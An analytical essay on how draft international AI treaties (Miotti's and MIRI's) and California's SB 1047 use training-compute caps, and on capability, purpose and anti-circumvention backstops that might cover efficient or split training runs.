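# Capability-based backstops and general anti-circumvention clauses in draft AI treaties

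## Why a limit on training compute may need a second clause behind it

Researchers and campaign groups have drafted several international treaties to stop, or at least slow, the development of the most capable AI systems. Most of these drafts rely on a compute cap, a limit on the computation anyone may use to train an AI system. But a developer can stay under the cap and still build the kind of system the treaty is meant to prevent, sometimes deliberately and sometimes because the technology has advanced. This gap has led to interest in backstops, broader clauses that apply where the cap does not. A backstop may ban a level of capability regardless of the compute used to reach it, work done for a certain purpose, or arrangements that follow the treaty's wording but defeat its aim. Lawyers have decades of experience with such clauses in arms control, drug law and tax law, but none in AI treaties.

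No treaty of this kind is in force. In late 2026, the United States has the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments under which AI companies agreed to establish safety standards and best practices, according to a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Campaigners are still asking governments for a ban, as in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026).

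### What a compute cap counts

Training a neural network means repeatedly running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, a little each time. Each arithmetic step in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total over a run is the run's training compute. A common rule of thumb for language models is six FLOP per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word), so a model with 70 billion parameters that reads 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP to train.

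A developer can calculate a run's training compute before it starts, and an inspector can check the figure during the run from the number of chips and the hours they have been running. Nvidia's H100, the usual unit in this literature, performs very roughly 5 × 10^14 FLOP a second in practice. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP would take a thousand H100s a little over three weeks, and sixteen of them about four years.

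*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) caps training compute at 10^24 FLOP. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants a halt to frontier AI development, and they concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They chose to limit compute because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find. Critics explain the appeal of this approach in much the same way. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that US policy came to rely far too heavily on compute because compute is easy to measure, unlike intent and context of use.

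Compute has also tracked capability, which is why anyone thought of it as a proxy in the first place. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 standard tests into a single scale. They found that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k ln F + b

Across three families of Meta's Llama models, each built with a single recipe, the estimated return to scale averages 0.168. At that rate, ten times the training compute adds about 0.39 points of capability, on a scale where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. A cap on training compute would prevent this substantial and fairly predictable gain, but it would not limit gains from better algorithms and data.

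### How fast the number goes stale

Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. One year after the treaty starts, a training run of 10^24 FLOP can produce a model as capable as one that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. After two years, it can match one that took 9 × 10^24. In general, if the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a developer who complies with a cap of F can train a model that would have taken F × r^t when the treaty began.

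Threefold a year is near the low end of the published estimates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses this figure and gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 but would need only about 1,000 in 2024. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is sixfold a year for the most capable models at each date, or ninefold for the models with the most efficient methods. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The last column of the table shows when a developer could use 8 × 10^23 FLOP, safely under the cap, to reach a capability that required 5 × 10^24 FLOP when the treaty began, about the training compute of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B.

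| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | What a 10^24 run matches after two years | Time until 8 × 10^23 does the work of 5 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Low end in Barnett | 9 × 10^24 | 20 months |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, central | 3.6 × 10^25 | 12 months |
| 9× | Ho and colleagues, most efficient methods | 8.1 × 10^25 | 10 months |
| 60× | High end in Barnett | 3.6 × 10^27 | 5 months |

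These rates are very uncertain. The sixfold figure has a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50, mainly because the three Llama families give different values of k. It is also unclear whether the rate would hold under the cap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce a well-known estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from small models and measured the loss of efficiency. Even when they also drew on the literature, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. They extrapolated that most of the remainder came from changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as its predecessor at an easy performance target and 29 times at a harder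 one. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, also found slow progress at small scale. At 10^19 FLOP, efficiency gains from 2019 to 2025 were 12-fold from better data and 3.7-fold from better models, or a little under twofold a year if the two gains multiply.

So a cap might slow its own erosion by keeping everyone below the scales at which the large efficiency gains appear. This seems right but incomplete. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues used models of under 30 million parameters, which are tiny compared with what 10^24 FLOP can train, and any gains that appear at 10^24 FLOP would remain available under the cap. Gains from better data are also hard for a treaty to address, since cleaning and selecting text is not training and may add very little to the FLOP that inspectors count.

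The newest measurements are OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, released in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

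Adding 7.1 to the table would be a mistake. A cap would stop a developer from lowering loss by using more compute, but not by using compute better, and a loss curve alone can't show which happened. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the break in the loss curve occurred because OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and caught up on compute. If so, part of the break is a one-off. Composite capability scores do not show the same break. METR tentatively attributes this discrepancy to differences in how well models use extra output, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

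The same data are clearer for the years before the break. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little in loss; nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came after pretraining. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes this gap largely to reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Pachocki proposes basing common limits between companies on loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects on behalf of the rival developer Anthropic that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning at all.

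A cap on total training FLOP does better here because it counts both stages, but it still leaves much progress untouched. Ho and colleagues estimate that with compute held fixed, better methods alone would add about 0.3 capability points a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), compared with 0.55 for the frontier as a whole. On those numbers, a perfectly enforced cap would remove slightly less than half of the growth. Fixing loss instead of compute gives a similar result. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov reports that among models whose parameters anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the frontier. Both estimates describe progress without a limit in place. Under a limit, developers would put far more effort into whatever it left unrestricted.

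Algorithmic progress also makes verification harder. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets people keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. On the rough figure above, 16 chips need four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is slow enough to be tolerable. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, then after two years the same chips need only about five months to reach the same capability. Barnett expects that if this continues long enough, controlling AI through compute will stop working altogether.

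The draft allows the parties to keep lowering the cap as training methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, holding capability constant would mean cutting the cap from 10^24 to 10^22, the level at which the draft begins to require approval and monitoring, in just over four years. At sixfold, the same cut would be needed in about two and a half years. Each cut would ban more ordinary work and require states to agree on how far methods have advanced, which is already a judgement about capability, made late and expressed as a number. The draft also restricts research into better methods, which would slow the improvement that weakens the cap if states could enforce the restriction.

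### Three kinds of backstop

Legal theorists distinguish rules, whose content is fixed in advance, from standards, whose content someone decides case by case. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. A compute cap is a rule. It is under-inclusive where it misses conduct that the treaty aims to prevent, and over-inclusive where it catches harmless conduct, such as a huge training run that produces only a weather model. Gupta and Reddie make both complaints about compute thresholds. Their examples of dangerous systems below the threshold include the small models, with only millions of parameters, that Ukraine's military runs on modest hardware. How much such examples matter depends on the treaty's purpose. They count heavily against a threshold meant to control weapons, but much less against one meant to prevent superintelligence, since no one fears that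 a targeting model will outsmart humanity.

A capability backstop bans or regulates a system based on what it can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. One version is the equivalence clause, which covers any system that performs as well as one trained above the cap at a stated date. Fixing the date keeps the bar in place as methods improve. The clause directly addresses the erosion shown in the table, but it requires someone to test systems and decide what "as well as" means.

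The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a different method, called the general purpose criterion, which defines what is banned by intended purpose rather than by a closed list. A poison unknown when the treaty was written is therefore banned if someone makes it as a weapon, while a dangerous industrial chemical stays legal for use in a factory. An AI treaty that took this approach might prohibit any work intended to produce artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, although each draft defines the term differently. Inspectors would then need evidence of what developers intend.

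A general anti-circumvention clause targets arrangements that comply with a treaty's wording but defeat its purpose. The closest model is the general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) in tax law, which denies the benefit of arrangements that abuse the tax rules. Drafters can also write a specific anti-circumvention rule that blocks one known way around a limit, for instance by counting related companies' training runs together. Specific rules are easier to apply, but they cover only the methods that drafters foresaw.

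### Four cases under a 10^24 cap

The cases below are hypothetical, and each assumes a treaty whose only limit is a cap of 10^24 FLOP on training. All four developers stay within the cap.

1. The efficient run. A company trains a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and it equals models that took 5 × 10^24 when the parties set the cap. The company wanted a cheaper product and had no thought of evading anything. The improvement is a little over sixfold, which the central estimate in the table would deliver in a year.

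2. The divided run. One project needs 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Its managers declare it as two runs of 9 × 10^23 in two countries, each a tenth below the cap. The split has no technical or commercial point. Here the count itself is false in substance, though each declaration is accurate on its face.

3. The different method. A developer builds a highly capable system without training in the treaty's sense, so that the number of FLOP to declare is zero. One could imagine a system assembled from existing models that gains its ability from very long computation at the time of use. Barnett treats new paradigms as speculative, but places this sort of inference scaling partway between them and ordinary progress.

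4. The surprise. A hospital supplier trains a medical model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the cap. Only when testers try it on other work does it prove generally capable. The supplier neither intended this nor knew of it, and by then the model exists. Deleting it may not settle the matter, because other states could find it impossible to verify that every copy has gone.

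## What the published draft treaties say

Two proposals for an AI treaty are complete enough to read article by article. Miotti (2023), then at the company Conjecture, drafted a short Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published a much longer text, in two versions. Both proposals cap training at 10^24 FLOP and add broader language that covers less than it first appears to.

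### Miotti's treaty: a cap and a ban on human-level AI

Article II(1) of Miotti's treaty bans the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold. Article II(3) sets the threshold at 10^24 FLOP of training compute, which it describes as "a proxy for the model's capabilities". Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, states must regulate developers, for example by requiring outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. Compute is only the initial basis for these thresholds. The parties could presumably switch to another measure later, such as a score on a set of tests, without amending Article II(1), but Miotti does not develop the idea.

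Article II(4) is a capability backstop. It bans the development and use of human-level AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI), ASI and "other forms of highly dangerous artificial intelligence systems", and does not mention compute. Human-level AI and AGI share one definition, which is AI that performs at human level "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks". ASI is defined as AI that exceeds human level in most or all domains.

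Article II(4) applies regardless of the developer's intention or method, so it could in principle cover the efficient run, the different method and the surprise. That depends on whether the system counts as human-level, and the treaty provides no test for this and names nobody to apply one. The phrase "a wide variety" in the definition is very loose. The strongest models of 2026 arguably meet the definition already, in which case the clause would ban products in daily use. But a government that wanted to protect its own developers could point to tasks where models still fail, and the clause would then cover almost nothing. "Highly dangerous" is also loose, because Article I defines "dangerous" systems, which include any that pose severe global or national security risks, but does not explain what "highly" adds.

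An international agency might settle disputes over the treaty's interpretation, but Article VI only commits the parties to negotiate in good faith to create one. Until it exists, Article XII leaves these disputes to consultation and other peaceful means that the states involved choose. The agency may lift the treaty's cap, the Moratorium Threshold, once it has compelling evidence that it can build human-level AI and ASI safely. But nothing in the treaty lifts the backstop in Article II(4), so these systems would still be illegal. This looks like an oversight that would be easy to fix.

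Article XI of Miotti's draft confirms that states may regulate domestically by criteria other than FLOP, such as benchmark performance and dangerous capabilities. So Miotti considered capability criteria but left each state to decide whether to adopt them at home, and a state that does so gains no right to object when another doesn't.

The treaty's definition of FLOP has a more basic gap because it counts only single-precision operations, which use 32-bit numbers. Developers do most of the arithmetic in large training runs with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which is faster. Under a literal reading, even a very large run of this kind involves few FLOP as the treaty defines them. The MIRI draft closes this gap by counting either the total operations in the format the developer used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. This definition serves as a specific anti-circumvention rule and is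 easy to include.

### The MIRI draft: broad promises and a licence

Scher and colleagues give the fullest version of the MIRI text in an appendix to their 2025 paper. In Article I, each party promises not to develop or deploy ASI, or seek to, "by any means". Each also promises not to carry out or allow work that would "materially advance toward ASI", with the qualifier "as described in this Agreement".

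The ban on ASI itself covers a broad range of methods but a very narrow range of results. Article II defines ASI as AI with such superhuman cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for this directly. The threshold is also far too high for a treaty that is meant to halt progress before anyone builds AGI that could automate AI research. A model that equals gpt-oss-120B, as in the efficient run, is far below that threshold, and so is a medical model that turns out to be good at other work.

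The ban on activities that advance toward ASI therefore has to fill a large gap, but it may not do so, because the words "as described in this Agreement" tie it to the specific restrictions elsewhere in the text. Article II similarly leaves Articles IV to IX to specify the scope of "dangerous AI activities". Read narrowly, the ban allows any activity that no other article restricts, however far it advances toward ASI. A broader reading has some support. Article II allows the scope to grow as the agreement operates, and the commentary contrasts Article I, which is also meant to prevent ASI made by accident, with the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind. But a state defending its own project would rely on the article and ignore the commentary.

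The notes to Article IV explain why the draft centers on numerical caps on training compute. The drafters would prefer to limit training by what the trained system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. They add that numerical caps avoid disputes over the meaning of qualitative language, and cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The comparison is imperfect because kilotons measure the explosion itself, while FLOP measure the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do.

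Article IV also contains the draft's strongest backstop, a licence requirement for training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Anyone planning such a run must first hand over the training code and give supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing, and either side may refuse or demand changes. The run may use only techniques on a whitelist kept by the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), the agreement's expert staff. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the CTB can pause that run or a whole class of runs.

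These powers deal with the efficient run quite well, because inspectors would see the new method before training began and could refuse it for not being on the whitelist. Nobody would have to prove that the finished model would equal some other model. However, the powers are almost open-ended. The article has no closed list of grounds for refusal, so the United States and China could each block the other's harmless runs.

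It is less clear whether the draft prohibits the divided run. The CTB would receive reports on both halves and would probably notice the matching code and data. The draft also sets a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, meaning any training after a model's initial training. If the managers train the halves one after the other, the second arguably counts as post-training, and its 9 × 10^23 FLOP is nine times that limit. If they train the halves in parallel and merge the results, each looks like an initial run below the cap on initial training. An inspector could argue that the two are one process, but the draft has no rule for adding up the runs of a single project.

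The licence also covers only training runs, which Article II defines as processes that optimise an AI's parameters. A system assembled from existing models, whose ability comes from long computation at the time of use, need not change any parameters. The draft relies on Article VIII to cover such systems. That article restricts research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification, and it expressly includes approaches to AI other than machine learning. However, its list of restricted topics refers to "methods for training general-purpose AI systems", so research on computation at the time of use could be restricted only under the article's general opening words. The commentary says the research restrictions should cover inference (running a trained model), but it would be better to include this in the article itself.

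Article VIII is the closest thing in the draft to an anti-circumvention clause for the 10^24 FLOP cap. It restricts research on training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". This could cover a laboratory that designs methods to get around the cap, but not one that uses ordinary methods and declares one project as two. A separate rule prohibits parties from splitting up chip stocks to avoid monitoring.

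Article XIII allows the CTB to test models produced by declared training. It does not cover models that predate the agreement and have not been trained further, or models from training runs too small to declare. The tests serve to "inform whether the thresholds" need revision, and the article does not give the CTB power to restrict a model it has tested. If a medical model proves generally capable, later developers may face a lower threshold, but the hospital supplier can keep its product. The supplier might even have had an easier path to approval, because Article IV lets the CTB make exceptions for medical technology.

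### How the versions differ

MIRI's other version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same 10^24 cap and the same definition of ASI. The draft says its authors are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, so it would be a mistake to read too much into single words, but some of the differences between the two versions are substantial.

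The website version is much stricter about research. It restricts any improvement in frontier methods that would raise capability or efficiency and, separately, all "research into computer artificial intelligence paradigms beyond machine learning". This second restriction applies whether or not the work brings ASI closer, so it would cover much harmless work, such as research on classical planning programs, although the agency could monitor that work rather than ban it. Scher and colleagues replaced this rule with a standard. Their text restricts only research that materially advances toward ASI or undermines verification, and it encourages work on specific applications. The website version would automatically cover a developer who abandoned machine learning for a different method, while the paper's version would require someone to judge how far the work advances toward ASI. Only the paper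 includes the provision on methods designed to evade the thresholds.

The paper tightens the approval rules for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. In the website version, a run counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond within thirty days, though the agency can give itself more time. The paper requires written approval from both countries' inspectors. It also adds a whitelist.

The website version and the paper differ most in their institutions. The website version creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, and most decisions need only a majority. In the paper, the council initially consists of the United States and China, decides by consensus and gives each a veto over the CTB. These voting rules affect how a broad clause would be interpreted. Under the website version,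 a majority could find that a project in one member's territory materially advances toward ASI, even over that member's objection. In the paper, either country could block such a finding. Challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, also need consensus in the paper, so either country could block a visit to its own territory. Although each would still have its own intelligence services, the broad language would bind third countries more firmly than the two countries where most frontier development takes place.

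The paper also changes the treaty verb "shall" to the present tense, so that a party "does not develop" ASI where previously it "shall not". International lawyers usually read "shall" as binding, and negotiators of a real treaty would probably restore it.

There are only two treaty texts. The version that Scher and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI omits the articles and refers readers to the full paper. MIRI's *Summary*, an informal guide from May 2026, keeps the same thresholds and procedures. It describes Article I as barring capabilities and technologies that "may lead to superintelligence". That phrase is looser than the article's own wording and would cover a large part of current AI research.

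### Related proposals

Miotti drew on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and an earlier proposal, the 2023 Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. Miotti's treaty does not adopt the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion, since none of its bans depends on a system's purpose. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that recommends a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty", cites both the 2023 proposal and Miotti's.

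Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* for closing the "gates" to AI that is smarter than human, autonomous and general-purpose, but proposes no treaty text. Because this ban would cover only autonomous systems, it would be narrower than one on Miotti's human-level AI. A medical model that proves good at many other tasks, but acts only when a doctor queries it, might fall outside the ban.

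Chapter 8 of Aguirre's essay (2025) also gives a reason to doubt capability backstops. It distinguishes AI development that governments must prohibit from powerful general systems that they must manage. Prohibitions need definitions that are "as crisp as possible", and practical verification and enforcement. Management will involve grey areas, so it depends on strong institutions. Compute suits prohibitions because inspectors can count it with little ambiguity. A ban on "highly dangerous" systems lacks the crisp definition that Aguirre wants for prohibitions.

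This is a fair objection to Article II(4) of Miotti's treaty. It is weaker against the MIRI licence, which uses a numerical threshold for the outright ban and has inspectors judge capability below that threshold. Aguirre also observes that a developer can generally avoid a local prohibition by moving, which is the main weakness of leaving capability criteria to national law.

### Updating the number instead

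Both proposals also address the erosion of the cap by letting the parties change it. If the parties could do this fast enough, they might not need a backstop for efficient training runs.

Article III of Miotti's treaty has the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold. It acknowledges that dangerous systems will need less compute over time, but contains no formula for lowering the threshold and no voting rule. Under Article III of the MIRI draft, the head of the CTB may change the thresholds immediately where "inaction poses a security risk". The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

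Slow updates loosen the cap. If r is again the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, and the official cap lags d months behind, a developer training exactly at the cap can match a model that would have taken r^(d/12) times the intended limit.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | One month behind | Six months behind | Twelve months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.1 times the limit | 1.7 | 3 |
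| 6× | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 9× | 1.2 | 3 | 9 |
| 60× | 1.4 | 7.7 | 60 |

A one-month lag would be tolerable at most of these rates. An annual review is much weaker, but it at least stops the gap from compounding year after year.

However, a one-month lag is probably optimistic. The CTB would learn about better methods largely from the runs it monitors and the models it tests, so somebody would usually have to train an efficient model before the CTB could adjust the number. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer design alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress, and they warn that the next such jump could come with little notice. Scheduled reviews cannot anticipate these jumps. The whitelist gives some protection, because a developer could not lawfully use an unlisted method above 10^22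 FLOP.

Either the United States or China can end an emergency cut after thirty days by withholding its consent. The stated purpose of this consensus rule is to protect against short-term pressure to relax the limits, and it does make the cap harder to raise. But when methods are improving, an unchanged cap becomes looser in effect, so the veto favours whichever country wants the looser treaty. The website version requires only a majority of its council, which makes it easier both to keep a cut and to raise the cap.

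With a threefold improvement each year, the allowance of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to fall along with the cap, to about five chips after one year and fewer than two chips after two years. Scher and colleagues already expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

### Systems that already exist

The larger problem with updating is that a lower cap can't stop a run that has already finished. At a sixfold yearly improvement, the efficient run becomes possible about twelve months after the treaty starts. A cap that had kept pace would by then be near 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the company's 8 × 10^23. If the cap is lowered before the run starts, comparing those two numbers is enough to stop the project, and nobody has to test a model. Lowering it during the run might also be enough, since the MIRI draft requires a party to halt any run that it discovers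 above the thresholds. But a thousand H100s could complete this run in under three weeks, so the company might finish the model before the cap is lowered.

Under the MIRI draft, a later cut does not affect that model. Article IV bans training runs, and this run was lawful when it ended, so the company can keep using and selling the model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once someone has trained a system that could cause catastrophic harm when run, governments must control inference as well as training, which would require "more invasive measures" than their framework contains. This is one of their main reasons for wanting to stop early.

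The same problem exists when the treaty takes effect. The authors count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them openly released. They consider it infeasible to stop people from using these models, so the draft limits further training to 10^23 FLOP per run. This limit prevents large modifications in a single run, but not gains that involve no training. Both proposals acknowledge that new ways of prompting can make an old model more capable.

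Miotti's treaty applies to existing models, because Article II(1) covers possession and use as well as development. If the parties cut the threshold to 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, a company with a finished model above that level must give it up. But a compute threshold is a poor guide to the capability of old models, because older methods produced less capability per FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb comes to roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The lower threshold would therefore ban GPT-3, which current models far surpass. The parties could exempt everything trained before the treaty, but that would also exempt the 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, which include far more capable systems than GPT-3.

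Even a well-aimed ban on an existing model needs a way to stop people from running it. Miotti's Article IV asks states to prepare emergency plans, which could include withdrawing customers' online access to a model. This works while the developer holds the only copies. Aguirre describes chips that would run only a licensed amount of computation before needing fresh permission, so a regulator could switch a model off by withholding the licence. Such chips would also help with models that prove unexpectedly capable or are trained by an unanticipated method, since they control use however the model was trained. But Scher and colleagues think on-chip controls able to resist a capable state would take another two to five years to develop, and older chips would need retrofitting.

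Fast updating could replace a capability backstop for future training runs that developers declare, but it does little about finished models and nothing about systems built without training.

### Which draft has which clause

The table compares the three sets of articles. It lists rules about one known method of circumvention separately, because a general anti-circumvention clause would have to cover any arrangement that defeats the treaty's purpose.

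| Kind of clause | Miotti | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24, and 10^23 for post-training | 10^24, and 10^23 for post-training |
| Ban on a level of capability | Human-level AI, AGI, ASI and "highly dangerous" systems | ASI only | ASI only |
| Equivalence clause | None | None | None |
| Wording about aims | Only a duty to report suspected attempts | Ban on seeking to develop ASI, with a presumption about aims | Ban on seeking to develop ASI, with a presumption about aims |
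| Research restrictions | None | Any gain in frontier methods, and all AI research beyond machine learning | Research that materially advances toward ASI or undermines verification |
| General anti-circumvention clause | None | None | None |
| Specific anti-circumvention rules | None | Counting of FLOP, splitting of chip stocks | The same, plus research on methods designed to evade the thresholds |
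| Changing the number | Yearly review, no voting rule | At once for thirty days, then by majority of 15 | At once for thirty days, then by US–Chinese consensus |
| Reach over finished models | Ban on possession and use above the cap | Limit on further training | Limit on further training |

None of these texts contains a true equivalence clause, which would compare AI systems with the models that a given amount of compute could produce at a stated date. Miotti's Article II(4) comes closest in form because it applies regardless of compute, but it compares AI systems with people. The MIRI draft has more of what such a clause would need. Its Article XIII already provides for a body that tests models, and a short addition could require that body to compare each model with a fixed set of reference models and restrict any that matched them.

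## Clauses that ban equivalent capability whatever compute was used

A capability backstop can take three forms. An absolute ban prohibits any system that has a named ability. An equivalence clause covers any system that scores at least as high on an agreed measure as models trained at the cap in a reference year. Under a designation clause, an authority uses listed criteria to decide case by case which systems the treaty covers.

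Miotti's draft treaty bans human-level AI outright, and MIRI's does the same for ASI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, is a more precise example. Its April version defined a "hazardous capability" by the harm it could enable. These harms included chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks with mass casualties, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage. The harm had to be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model. An ability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had trained the model further to bring it out.

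This is much tighter than "highly dangerous", but still hard to apply. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that supported the bill, warned that the $500 million figure would be extremely challenging to assess in preliminary testing, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis written for the bill's hearing. An absolute ban doesn't become outdated as training methods improve. Its main weakness is that drafters must know in advance which abilities to fear. The efficient run would fall under a ban on these hazards only if the company's model had one of them.

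### The equivalence test as a formula

An equivalence clause needs no such list. Let S(x) be the score of system x on the agreed measure, R the median score of a fixed set of reference models trained with about 10^24 FLOP in the reference year, and m a margin for measurement error. The clause covers x if

S(x) ≥ R + m

Suppose the reference year is 2025 and the parties choose five models. On Ho and colleagues' scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60, these models score 1.08, 1.15, 1.20, 1.24 and 1.33 (invented numbers), so R is 1.20. With a margin of 0.05, the clause covers anything that scores 1.25 or more. The efficient run scores 1.47, so the clause covers it even though the company used only 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

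Ho and colleagues' formula also converts the score back into the compute that the system would have taken with reference-year methods:

F_eq = 10^24 × e^((S(x) − R)/k)

With their average k of 0.168, the efficient run's 0.27-point lead gives about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the case as described.

Small drafting choices can move the line considerably. Using the best or worst reference model instead of the median would change the compute needed to reach it by a factor of about two. If drafters subtracted the 0.05 margin instead of adding it, the line would fall to 1.15. Ordinary 2025 methods reach that with 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so the backstop would ban runs that the cap allows. Adding the margin avoids this conflict, but the backstop then starts at about 1.35 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly above the cap.

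A fixed reference year keeps the capability threshold constant, but the compute needed to reach it can still fall. If it falls sixfold a year, reaching R takes about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP after five years, which the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored could perform in under five hours. If it falls threefold a year, they would need about six days. Progress may well be slower at such small scales, but at any of these rates, a growing number of people could break the clause without anyone noticing.

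### California's performance clause

SB 1047 came fairly close to putting an equivalence clause into law. By March 2024 the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" on commonly used benchmarks to a model trained above that threshold in 2024. The bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of covered models, but it did not ban the models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained that the bill included the performance clause because more efficient training would soon make the compute threshold insufficient on its own.

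The clause was narrower than it looks because it depended on the performance someone could expect from a given amount of compute, not on what the finished model could do. In effect, it was a compute threshold that fell as methods improved, without anyone having to set the rate in advance. A developer could apply it before training, which is an advantage. But it would miss a system built without training, which has no training compute to judge, and a model that turned out far better than anyone could reasonably have expected.

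There also seem to have been no models in the reference class. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, wrote that the largest models so far had probably used only about 10^25 operations. Developers would therefore have had to compare their models with hypothetical ones by extrapolation. A treaty with a 10^24 cap would avoid this problem, since dozens of models of that size or larger already exist.

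In an early coalition letter, CalChamber (2024), California's chamber of commerce, objected that it was unclear what the clause meant in practice and that such thresholds would be obsolete within a year. The Senate committee agreed that the definition lacked clarity and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted, which the bill did not specify.

The complaint about obsolescence is weaker, because the performance clause was meant to keep the compute threshold from going out of date. It still has some force, because many ordinary new models would match a 2024 frontier model within a few years, and a law aimed at a handful of leading companies would then cover many others. That broader coverage is the intended result in a treaty meant to hold capability at a fixed level.

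The bill also used a second equivalence test as a safe harbour for harmless models. A developer could claim an exemption if its model would do worse on the relevant benchmarks than another model and have no greater general capability. That other model had to be one that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or one that had already qualified.

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 with the performance clause intact. On 5 June 2024, an amendment in the California Assembly removed it. To be covered, models now had to exceed 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million in computing power. "We're not looking to cover startups," Wiener said of the change, according to Transformer's *Wiener*.

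Mowshowitz's blog post *SB 1047 Is Weakened* pointed out that the bill had previously grown stronger over time and would now grow weaker. The post cites a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. At that price, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so a model needed more compute to meet the cost test than to meet the compute test. Every further fall in the price of computing would exempt stronger models. At the same price, the efficient run would cost only about $560,000.

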